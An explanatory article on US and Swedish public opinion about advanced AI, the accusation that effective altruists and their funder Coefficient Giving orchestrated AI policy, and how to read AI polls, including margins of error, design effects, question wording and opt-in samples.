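# Public attitudes toward advanced AI and the belief that a small group steers it

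## The terms, the people and the organisations

Public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) has itself become a political issue. In surveys and interviews, many people expect AI to change their lives greatly, distrust the companies that build it, and doubt that those in charge represent them. A separate dispute concerns who has shaped AI policy. In 2023 journalists and critics began to argue that effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, had arranged much of that policy. US officials took up the accusation in 2025 and 2026, and some critics also accuse effective altruists of creating the public's fear of AI.

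### Power, belief and orchestration

Three claims tend to run together in this dispute:

1. *The power claim.* A few companies and people in fact hold great power over AI.
2. *The belief claim.* Many members of the public think that they do.
3. *The orchestration claim.* One particular network, effective altruism, planned AI policy and brought it about.

The power claim, the belief claim and the orchestration claim can each be true while another is false, as an imaginary country shows. Three firms there train every strong AI model and answer to nobody, but most citizens think parliament is in charge. The power claim is true and the belief claim is false. Then a newspaper exposes the firms and the citizens change their minds, so the belief claim becomes true as well. The orchestration claim is still false if the firms' own lobbyists wrote the country's AI law without help from any effective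 altruist. In a second version of the country, thousands of small firms build the AI and none of them matters much, while a circle of effective altruist donors and advisers drafts an AI law and steers it through parliament. The orchestration claim is then true, but the power claim is false, at least for the technology itself. If most citizens still blame three powerful firms, the belief claim is true even though their belief is mistaken.

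The claims also need different evidence. A poll can establish the belief claim, but it can't show whether the believers are right. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges "a premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown of AI development. Even if Wang were right in every detail, that would not settle whether the altruists, the companies or the White House have the final say over AI.

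### What "AI" refers to

"Advanced AI" means AI systems at or beyond the level of today's strongest models, including future systems that would match or exceed people at most mental work. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is a narrower but less clearly defined term. It usually means a system that can do most mental work at least as well as a person, but writers disagree about how much it must be able to do, how well, and whether it must be able to learn an unfamiliar job by itself. Much of the worry about both is about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its own future.

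Most poll questions use none of these terms. They refer only to "AI", and respondents decide what it means. One person thinks of a chatbot that helps with homework, another of software that sorts job applications, and a third of a machine that outwits its makers. Two people who say they are "very concerned" may therefore be concerned about different things. A finding about "AI" applies to advanced AI only if the question, or a follow-up, makes clear that respondents had advanced AI in mind.

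### Effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) grew out of Giving What We Can, which the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Twenty-three people joined at the launch, and membership had passed 11,500 by 2026. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the idea as treating charity "like a math problem" and working out which causes saved the most lives per dollar. The movement got its name in 2011, when Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, formed a joint umbrella body and voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism.

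Malaria prevention and farm animal welfare were typical early causes in effective altruism. Worry about AI came partly from older groups outside the movement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, now in Berkeley, was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024, was founded in 2005. People from both institutes mixed with the first effective altruists. Ord worked at Bostrom's institute, which shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

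EA's method of choosing problems then led it to AI risk. Effective altruists commonly rank problems on three scales: how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, how little money and attention it already gets, and how far extra money would help. In the mid-2010s the risk of an AI catastrophe scored very high on the first two for anyone who took it seriously, since it might affect everybody and hardly anyone was working on it. The third was always the weak point, because it was far from obvious what a donor could usefully pay for. Longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a top priority, strengthened the case, because extinction would prevent all of those generations from existing. Someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years can reach the same conclusion without longtermism.

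The EA Survey, run by the research group Rethink Priorities, tracks the shift. In 2015 respondents clearly put global health and poverty first. By 2024 they rated AI risks about as highly, as Pedersen and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*: 35% called AI a top priority and 30% called global health one, while about 70% rated each at least a near-top priority. The most committed members lean furthest toward AI. When asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents who described themselves as highly engaged gave 38.9% to longtermist causes, which include global catastrophic risks, and 29.6% to helping people in the near term. Less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%.

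Organisations also shifted towards AI. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI, which it thought companies might plausibly build within a decade. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, resists the conclusion that the movement has become an AI lobby. "I think it would be false to say EA is AI safety," he told the news agency AFP in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), adding that global health has for years received much more money. Robinson has an obvious interest in that answer, but the survey gives it some support, since EA looks more like a global health movement than an AI one unless one counts only its most active adherents.

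EA grew steadily until November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been EA's most famous supporter and one of its major funders. The FTX Foundation, which he launched in February 2021, gave to several EA organisations and shut down in the same month that the exchange collapsed. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. EA's reputation and budget suffered for several years afterwards. By autumn 2026 Robinson was describing a recovery, citing attendance at a conference in New York that October.

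EA keeps no membership roll, so the best picture of its members comes from the volunteers who fill in the survey, 2,078 of them in 2024. According to the figures Forlini cites, 68.8% were men, 75% were white, 70% leaned left and 4.5% leaned right, and the average age was 32.4. Of those who named a university, nearly 30% had attended one ranked in the world's top 25. About 40% fewer people answered than in 2022, and nobody knows how closely respondents resemble the rest of the movement. Rethink Priorities suspects that less engaged people are less likely to take part. The survey therefore probably describes EA's core better than its less engaged members, though the core is arguably what matters in a dispute about influence over policy.

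The EA movement has no leader or official spokesperson, and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports local groups and events without directing them. This is evidence against EA being a single, centrally directed organisation, but an organised group could still exist within it, particularly where one funder supplies much of the money.

### The funder, the safety movement and the companies

That funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest EA-linked source of money for AI safety work. It began in 2011, when Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz were setting up their foundation, Good Ventures, and asked for advice from GiveWell, which searches for the most effective charities. Moskovitz had made a fortune as a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana (GiveWell, 2017). According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the joint project became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated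 from GiveWell in 2017, and took its present name in November 2025. It now has more than 150 staff. Older documents and many of the accusations call it "Open Philanthropy" or "Open Phil".

AI is one of more than a dozen causes the funder supports. It also pays for malaria vaccine trials, campaigns against factory farming, lead-poisoning prevention and efforts to get more housing built. When announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) wrote that from 2015 it had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". The funder was praising its own record to prospective donors, and the institutes in Berkeley and Oxford had already been at work for a decade or more by 2015. Still, its account partly agrees with that of critics who call its role decisive.

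In the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna described what the AI money funds. Some of it goes to finding out what the strongest systems can do, through tests of dangerous capabilities and through journalism about where AI is heading. Some pays for safeguards, including technical research and policy think tanks. The rest trains people who work on AI safety and places them in government, universities and civil society. This list interests the funder's critics because journalism, think tanks and government staff are the usual means of changing policy. Tuna also said that for most of those years she cared more about global health, and that she became convinced AI was urgent by watching the technology advance and trusting colleagues who knew it better. By her account, the ideas about AI came more from the staff than from the donors.

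The AI safety movement is the wider set of researchers, funders and campaigners who work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. It overlaps with EA, but an effective altruist may care only about malaria nets, and a computer scientist may study how to control AI systems with no interest in ranking charities. The boundary has also been shifting. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on EA's own forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, another essay from within EA, reports that some people see EA as a legacy movement that will fade as AI safety rises. This makes effective altruists in AI policy hard to count. A critic who includes everyone who ever went to an EA meeting may get a much higher total than a defender who includes only people who still use the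 label.

The leading AI companies are the few firms that train the most capable models, chiefly OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Many effective altruists work at all three, often on safety. Money also links effective altruism to these companies. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The funder also has AI investments, and in October 2026 the Against Malaria Foundation announced that it would receive part of the proceeds (*Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). The next wave of AI safety funding depends on two stock-market listings, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

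Anthropic has the closest ties to EA. Scribner notes that *Time* magazine found deep EA connections among Anthropic's early staff and funders, though neither the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. The AFP report carried by eNCA calls Dario Amodei a key figure in the movement's early days who now keeps his distance from it. Both descriptions can be accurate, since he could have been important to the movement without calling himself an effective altruist. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading advocate of EA who works at Anthropic.

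People draw opposite conclusions from these ties. The Trump administration accuses effective altruists of using fear to hold AI companies back. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to those companies to hold them back. The overlap of people and money is real, but it is not enough to show which view is right.

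### Influence, orchestration, capture and astroturfing

*Influence* means making a policy or an opinion more likely than it would otherwise have been. A donor who pays for a campaign in favour of a law that was already certain to pass therefore has no influence on its passage.

*Orchestration* is influence by actors who agree on an aim, divide the work among themselves and largely bring about the result. Sharing beliefs or a funder is not enough. If ten groups take money from Coefficient Giving and each lobbies for a bill it already favoured, they may well have influence. Calling it orchestration would require evidence that they chose the bill together and divided the work, and that the bill would probably have failed without them.

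*Regulatory capture* means bending public rules to serve the firms they are meant to govern. An example would be a licence for AI models that only the richest companies could afford, if those companies had pressed for it to shut out smaller rivals. Capture can happen without effective altruists, and a company can pursue it while sincerely believing that its product is dangerous.

*Astroturfing* means disguising a funded campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary citizens. A campaign group that names its donors on its website isn't disguising anything, so it is practising advocacy, even if one billionaire pays for all of it. If citizens were already worried about AI, their concern is still genuine when a foundation rents them a hall.

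## What a poll answer about AI can show

Polls are the main evidence for the claim that people believe a small group steers advanced AI, and for most other claims about the public's view of AI. When people say that AI will do more harm than good, pollsters record the same answer from someone who has thought so for years and someone who had never considered the matter before the interviewer called.

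### Settled opinions and answers made up on the spot

A settled opinion is one a person holds before the interview and would probably repeat a few months later. An answer made up on the spot depends on whatever is in the person's mind then, such as that morning's headline or the previous question. It may be sincere and still express a general mood, but a slightly different question might have drawn a different answer.

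Asking the same people twice can help show whether their answers reflect opinions they actually hold. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,241 people in February or March 2026 and again in June or July, then measured the correlation between their first and second answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first answers predicted the second perfectly, and 0 that they did not help predict them. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's likely impact on the United States over the next ten years, 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month, and 0.56 for how much they had heard about it. Expectations about AI were roughly as stable as people's reports of their own behaviour, which suggests that most people do have an opinion, though not a firm one. Some of the changes in people's answers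 also reflected real changes in opinion. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's area rose from 49% to 61% between the two rounds, far more than chance would explain.

The overall result changed much less than individual answers did. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country fell from 41.9% to 39.5%, a change that could be due to chance. When people change their answers at random, those who become more negative roughly cancel out those who become more positive, so a poll can describe public opinion fairly well even if many people would answer differently next month.

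"Don't know" answers show where people lack opinions. Only 8% of Annenberg's respondents were unsure about AI's overall impact on the country, but 26% were unsure about its effect on household utility bills, 30% about competition with China, and 33% about whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulation. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 5% gave no opinion, compared with 17% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Most of the second group answered anyway, and 61% of the group chose "more harm". Many of those answers were probably improvised, but they don't explain the overall result, because 54% of the people who said they knew a great deal also expected more harm.

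The number of "don't knows" depends heavily on whether the pollster offers that answer. Quinnipiac's interviewers did not offer it when they asked about AI's good and harm, and 11% of all adults gave no opinion. They did offer it when they asked whether AI's developers represent the respondent's interests, and 46% chose it. Offering "neither" can have the same effect. In October 2026, the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) poll asked half its sample which party they trusted to handle AI. The Democrats led the Republicans by 26% to 19%, but 49% chose "neither", the highest share for any of the 13 issues listed. Without that option, news reports might have emphasized a Democratic lead on AI.

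Some researchers try to avoid improvised answers by informing people first. In the questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation (2025), respondents read about problems with existing AI programs, including wrong information, flawed decisions and unintended bias, before they see proposals for rules. Compared with answers given without a briefing, their answers are better evidence of what people would think if they looked into the subject, but worse evidence of what people think now. They also depend on who wrote the briefing.

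### Five surveys and the middle answer

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), written for Our World in Data, Max Roser compared five US surveys from that year: the Annenberg, Quinnipiac, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos and Pew Research Center (2026) polls, and a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, reported in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Roser used only surveys that drew their samples at random and published their full wording.

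| Survey | Question | Sample | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 3,488 adults, mostly online | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | Does AI do more harm or more good? | 3,270 adults, online | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Will AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years be positive or negative? | 1,320 adults, online | 39% | 35% | 18% |
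| Quinnipiac University, March | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | 1,397 adults, by telephone | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | Is AI good or bad for society? | 2,545 adults, online | 57% | Not offered | 42% |

*Questions are paraphrased. "In between" means an answer such as "equally concerned and excited".*

The negative share is nearly the same in the Pew and Quinnipiac polls, at 52% and 55%, but the positive share is 9% in Pew's and 34% in Quinnipiac's. The two questions measure slightly different things, since a person can be more worried than excited about AI and still expect it to do more good than harm. The gap therefore doesn't show that nearly everyone who chose Pew's middle answer would lean positive if they had to pick a side. Gallup's question is closer to Quinnipiac's but includes a middle answer. Its negative share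 is 16 points lower than Quinnipiac's and its positive share is 25 points lower, so the middle answer seems to attract people who would otherwise choose either side, and somewhat more of those who would choose the positive one.

Some people who choose the middle answer do have mixed feelings. Quinnipiac also asked about excitement and concern in separate questions. It found that 35% of adults were very or somewhat excited about AI and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults must have been both. Pew's 9% is therefore a poor measure of how many Americans see anything good in AI. Only 6% told Quinnipiac they were very excited, so its 34% is an equally poor measure of how many are enthusiastic.

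Roser's conclusion that the balance is negative however pollsters ask holds for the five broad questions in the table, but not for some narrower questions in the same surveys. A claim that "Americans are against AI" therefore leaves out differences between questions. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that respondents split 50% to 49% on whether AI was good or bad for them personally. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one, while 6% expected a positive effect on personal privacy and 69% a negative one.

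The choice of question can also change the apparent trend. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. The middle answer fell ten points and "more excited" fell five. Pew's figure for concern has since stayed between 50% and 52%. Gallup's share for "more harm than good" was 40% in 2023, fell to 31% by 2025 and returned to 39% in 2026. Gallup's results therefore suggest that Americans warmed to AI between 2023 and 2025, while Pew's do not.

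### The margin of error

Chance decides whom a random poll reaches. Suppose that exactly half of all adults expect AI to do more harm than good. A random sample of them will usually come out near 50%, but seldom exactly on it. In a simple random sample, where every adult is equally likely to take part, the typical size of the miss is the standard error:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true share and n is the number of interviews. For p = 0.5 and Quinnipiac's 1,397 adults, the standard error is 0.0134, or 1.34 percentage points. About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, so the margin of error is 1.96 × 1.34, or about 2.6 points.

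Quinnipiac's published margin is 3.3 points. It is wider than the margin for a simple random sample of the same size because it includes the design effect, which measures the precision lost when a pollster weights a lopsided sample. For example, a poll of 100 people might include only 20 who are under 40, although that group makes up 40% of the population. The pollster corrects the balance by counting each younger person as 2 and each older person as 0.75. The result then depends heavily on 20 people, so a few unusual answers among them can shift it. A common formula for the design effect multiplies the number of interviews by the sum of the squared weights and divides by the square of the summed weights. Here that is 100 × 125 / 10,000, or 1.25, so the 100 interviews are only as informative as 80 from a simple random sample.

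The design effect can also be estimated from a published margin of error. Quinnipiac's margin of 3.3 points is about 1.26 times the 2.6 points for a simple random sample of the same size. Squaring 1.26 gives a design effect of about 1.6, so its 1,397 interviews were as precise as a simple random sample of a little under 900. Annenberg publishes its design effect, 1.67, which gives a margin of about 3.5 points on 1,320 interviews.

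A poll's margin of error applies to each percentage separately, though readers often apply it to the gap between two answers. That gap has a larger margin, because a person who switches answers lowers one percentage and raises the other. In Quinnipiac's poll, the gap between the 55% who expected "more harm" in daily life and the 34% who expected "more good" is 21 points, give or take about 6, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. On health care, the same poll had 45% expecting more harm and 43% more good, a gap too small to show which answer leads. The margin is also larger for a change between two polls. Quinnipiac's "more harm" figure for daily life rose 11 points from 44% in April 2025, which is well beyond chance if the earlier poll was about as precise. Pew's rise from 50% to 52% between 2025 and 2026 could easily be chance.

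The margin of error is larger for small groups. Annenberg's survey included 213 people aged 18 to 29, for whom the margin is nearly 9 points if the design effect is the same as in the full sample. A five-point shift among young people in one such survey is therefore very weak evidence that their views changed.

The margin of error also covers only the chance variation in who is sampled. In its notes on an earlier poll, Quinnipiac University (2025) warns that "unmeasured factors" may affect any survey. The shares of positive answers in the Gallup and Quinnipiac polls differ by 25 points, several times either poll's margin of error, and most of that difference probably comes from the middle answer.

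### Random samples and volunteers

Quinnipiac's interviewers call randomly generated phone numbers. The other four surveys in the table use panels whose organisers recruited members at random, mostly by writing to randomly chosen addresses. Many people refuse, which is one reason for the weighting, but nobody can join just by signing up, as anyone can with an opt-in panel. Opt-in panels usually offer small rewards, and some members click through the questions as fast as they can.

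Roser left out opt-in polls and gives an example of why. One such poll suggested that a fifth of US adults under 30 considered the Holocaust a myth. Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, and the figure was 3%.

Careless answers alone can produce a gap of that size. Suppose that 3% of young adults hold the belief and that a third of an opt-in sample picks "agree" or "disagree" at random. The two thirds who answer honestly add 2 percentage points to "agree" and the third who answer at random add about 17, for a total of 19%. If people were evenly split on a question, the same random answers wouldn't change the result. Bad opt-in data distorts estimates of rare beliefs the most. If only a few people think that a hidden group controls AI, an opt-in poll could easily make them look like a substantial minority.

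On common opinions, the better opt-in panels can produce results close to those of random panels. YouGov (2026), whose panel members sign themselves up, found in March that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, 16% expected positive effects, and 27% were in between. In an Annenberg survey from about the same time, the figures for AI's impact on the country were 42% negative, 17% positive and 32% in between.

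YouGov gets this close partly by selecting respondents to resemble the population. For a national poll by UMass Lowell (2026), it interviewed 1,092 people and matched them down to 1,000 by gender, age, race and education. Matching corrects only for traits that the pollster has measured. This could bias AI polls, because people who enjoy answering online surveys may also be keener on new technology than others of the same age and education. In the summer Annenberg survey, 21% of adults had not used AI in the past month, and 54% of those non-users expected a negative impact, compared with 29% of heavy users. If an online panel had 10% non-users and 55% heavy users, instead of Annenberg's 21% and 34%, the overall result would change from 39% negative and 18% positive to about 35% and 22%. Negative views would still outnumber positive ones, but the gap would shrink by more than a third.

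### Changing the words

Comparing polls by different organisations rarely isolates the effect of wording, because the polls differ in too many other ways. In December 2025 Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters whether AI "programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America; 41% said good and 40% said bad. The mention of ChatGPT may have contributed to the even split, since it could bring a useful tool to mind. The date, the restriction to registered voters, or the online sample, which Napolitan filled partly by quota, may also have contributed.

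Pew changed the wording of its question between two surveys of the same panel. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that such programs learn tasks people typically do. In 2022 it dropped the explanation and asked simply about AI. The share who were more concerned than excited went from 37% to 38%. That suggests the definition mattered little, although a real change in opinion could have hidden its effect.

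An experiment can show whether a question's wording affects the answers. The researcher randomly assigns people in one sample to different versions of the question, so only wording or chance can explain a difference in their answers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports one such test. Respondents imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model has subjective experience. They then answered on a scale from opposition to support. One group read a version with safeguards, another read a version without them, and a control group read neither. Among members of the public, support was 48% with safeguards, 21% without them and 42% in the control group.

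Each group had about 250 people, so the difference between 42% and 48% could be chance, but the drop to 21% could not. The control group's answers were close to those of people who read about safeguards, perhaps because many people in the control group had assumed there would be some. This experiment changed a fact in the scenario as well as its phrasing. Ordinary poll questions leave out such facts, so a respondent asked about "powerful AI" has to guess whether anyone has tested it and who is in charge of it.

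Other changes of wording make little difference. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, randomly assigned them to three versions of a question about the risk of human extinction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer to each version in 2023 was 5% or 10%. Experts who have thought about a question before may be harder to sway than the public, but the result shows that wording effects need testing case by case.

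The order of the answers also matters, since some people pick the first one that seems acceptable. Pew reverses the order of "concerned" and "excited" for part of its sample, which spreads any advantage of being listed first evenly between them.

### Polls with a sponsor

Campaign groups and companies commission polls partly because a majority is useful in an argument. The sponsor usually approves the questions and can choose to publish only the results it likes. Without inventing any data, a group that wants AI regulated can benefit from a question about dangers, and an AI company can benefit from one about cures for disease.

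The simplest way to lead respondents is to ask whether they agree with a statement that few people would reject. The *Harris AI Poll*, sponsored by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, included the statement that AI should be regulated "to ensure adequate consumer protection". Disagreeing sounds like opposing consumer protection, and the statement mentions no drawback to regulation. Some people also tend to agree with whatever they read, and *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) lists this habit among the known weaknesses of surveys. Research!America (2026), an advocacy group for health research, instead asks which of two statements comes closer to the respondent's view. This removes the effect of that habit, but the sponsor still writes both statements.

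A question that presents two sides can still favour one of them. In March 2026 Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Only the second option came with a frightening consequence. Even so, 43% chose limited regulation as the bigger risk, 33% chose strict rules, and 23% were unsure. Because this result went against the slant of the question, it is stronger evidence of support for regulation than the same result from a neutral question would have been.

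A reader checking a sponsored poll should first look for the topline, the document that gives the exact questions and all the answers. Pew also marks in its topline where it has held questions back for later release. A press release with three percentages and no questionnaire deserves little trust. The reader should also be able to learn from the method statement who paid, how participants were recruited and whether the margin of error includes the design effect. Quinnipiac, for example, states that the university pays for all its polls. An organisation with an interest in AI can be just as open. *Polling on AI usage* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, used a random panel of 2,021 adults and offers the individual answers for download. Its change log records that an earlier method could produce impossible negative values at the lower end of the margin for small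 groups.

The best check on an advocacy group's poll is a similar result from pollsters with other sponsors. The AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that campaigns for tighter AI rules, found that 68% of respondents would support a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. That wording sounds mild and leaves out what happens to a model that fails. But 68% of Annenberg's respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 74% of Quinnipiac's said it was not doing enough. The institute's wording is therefore very unlikely to have created the demand for regulation, though these polls can't show how many people would support this review after hearing the case against it.

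## How much change and danger people expect from AI

Polls about AI's future can measure four different things: how large a change people expect, how soon they expect it, whether they think it will be good, and how likely they think a catastrophe is. Many questions don't separate the four, even though a person can expect AI to transform society and look forward to it, or expect very little from AI and still wish nobody had built it.

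### The size of the change

In August 2026 Anthropic, a company that sells AI, put mostly the same questions about what they expected from AI to its own staff and to a sample of US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

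Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study, explains that the researchers got these figures by asking when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, whether or not any company used it that way. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Staff and the public gave similar answers about what AI can do today but very different ones about 2030.

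Differences in method explain only a little of the 52-point gap. The 1,334 staff answered an internal company poll, while Morning Consult, a polling firm, surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in panel and asked half of them about 2027 instead of 2030. Adults could also answer "don't know", but staff could only skip a question. Between 12% and 21% of adults chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left them out of the percentages. If the Nobel question drew a typical share of these answers, the 39% who said yes were only 31% to 34% of everyone who answered it. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the public's figure was 44%.

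Experience probably explains more. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% told Anthropic that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of the company's own staff. Anthropic's employees work with the strongest models every day, and their jobs may suit AI better than nursing or bricklaying. The company also attracts people who already believe AI will become very powerful, and it profits when customers and investors believe the same. The 91% is therefore weak evidence that insiders are right, though it is good evidence of what they think.

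The public expects less change from AI than Anthropic's staff do, but its answers still imply a large change. Park describes how Anthropic's researchers fed each person's answers into the company's own economic model to calculate the US economic growth they implied for 2030. This was 5.4% for the median adult and 17.1% for the median member of staff. Nobody in the survey predicted either number, and another model would have produced different ones. But 5.4% would be roughly double the growth Americans have been used to in recent decades, so many people who would never say they expect a transformation gave answers that imply one.

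The two groups seem to reason alike about jobs. Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that the link was about equally strong. The groups disagree mostly about how capable AI will become, and much less about how very capable AI would affect employment.

### How soon people expect it

Most Americans expect AI to matter in their own lives soon, if it doesn't already. In a May 2026 Elon University survey, 18% of US adults said that AI already heavily influences their daily routine and 45% expected it to within five years, while 16% thought it would never affect them significantly (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). A slight majority in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll said that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

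A heavy influence on someone's routine could mean just a chatbot that plans meals and answers emails. The most careful study of when people expect larger changes comes from Sweden. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults between June and October 2024, and 1,026 replied. The researchers asked whether AI would lead to each of six developments, such as "a very large increase in unemployment in the future". Those who said yes to a development then chose a time frame for it, from less than a year to more than 20 years.

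| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 25% | 17% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 28% | 13% | 59% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| AI performing all jobs as well as humans | 13% | 15% | 72% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 10% | 25% | 66% |

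*Grouped from the shorter periods that Fors Connolly and colleagues report. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.*

Apart from medical breakthroughs, most Swedes thought that none of these things would ever happen. The minority who did expect them often expected them fairly soon. Of the 28% who thought AI would one day do every job as well as a person, nearly half expected it within ten years, and only about a fifth put it more than 20 years away. These figures don't support the paper's abstract, which describes human-level AI as something people "projected beyond 20 years". Uncontrollable superintelligence seemed more distant, though about half of those who expected it thought it would arrive within 15 years.

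Oddly, more Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (34%) than expected AI that could do all jobs as well as people (28%), so at least a few must have expected the first without the second. They may have been thinking of jobs like plumbing and nursing, which need hands as well as intelligence. They may also have made up their answers on the spot. AI researchers gave a similar pair of answers in a 2023 survey that Fors Connolly and colleagues cite. Their collective forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but it didn't give the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation until 2116. If specialists' dates can shift by 69 years when the question changes from tasks to occupations, a date given by a member of the public deserves little weight by itself.

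The Swedish answers are also more than two years old. Only a quarter of those invited replied, and people with a strong interest in AI may have been more likely to take part. Anthropic's figure for American adults rose five points within weeks, so a new Swedish survey might well find that more people expect large changes and expect them sooner.

### Whether the change will be good

In the United States, pessimists clearly outnumber optimists over every time span pollsters have asked about. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults from Pew's random panel in February 2026 about AI's impact over the next 20 years. For society, 40% expected a negative impact, 16% a positive one and 31% an equal mixture, while 13% were not sure. Annenberg found a similar balance when it asked about the next ten years. Probably few people distinguish 2036 from 2046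 when they answer, though they may expect much the same from both periods.

In the same Pew survey, people were less pessimistic about how AI would affect them personally, with 31% expecting the effect to be for the worse and 23% for the better. This may be partly because they hear about harm to strangers in the news, while their own experience of AI is mostly using a chatbot to find things out.

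People's views on the economy show most clearly that they can expect AI to bring a large change without expecting a good one. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 US adults by Axios and the polling firm CivicScience. Respondents expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs, and their overall sentiment was 42 on a scale from 0 to 100. This helps explain why only 19% of respondents expected AI to have a positive impact on the economy in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a survey from February and March 2026. People can believe that output will rise and still call the effect on the economy bad if they expect the gains to go to somebody else.

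Annenberg's respondents were hopeful about AI's effect on medical research but on little else. 24% expected AI to have a positive effect on how well government works, 22% on the creative arts, 17% on mental health and 5% on relations between the United States and China. Of those with a job, 41% were somewhat or very worried that they would lose it or some of their hours because of AI.

Some fears about AI are about purpose rather than money. In an Elon University survey, people had to choose between two statements, and 64% picked the one that said AI would undermine our sense of purpose by replacing people in most tasks. The other 36% picked the one that said freedom from routine work would help people find more meaning. There was no middle option, so some of the 64% probably lean only slightly that way. But the statement they chose includes the assumption that AI will replace people "in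 most tasks", which would be a very large change.

In an interview with Wiblin, Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, described a "night and day" gap between the public's apprehension and the optimism of AI insiders. Combined with Anthropic's results, this suggests that insiders expect more from AI than the public does and feel more positive about what they expect.

Swedes divide differently. Fors Connolly and colleagues used latent class analysis to sort respondents into three groups with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, the optimists (47%), expected medical breakthroughs and mostly higher living standards, with little harm. Another 42% were ambivalent. About four in five of them expected medical breakthroughs, but around two thirds or more expected mass unemployment, damage to democracy and uncontrollable superintelligence. The remaining 11% expected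 very little benefit or harm. Swedes with higher education had 1.69 times the odds of being optimistic rather than ambivalent.

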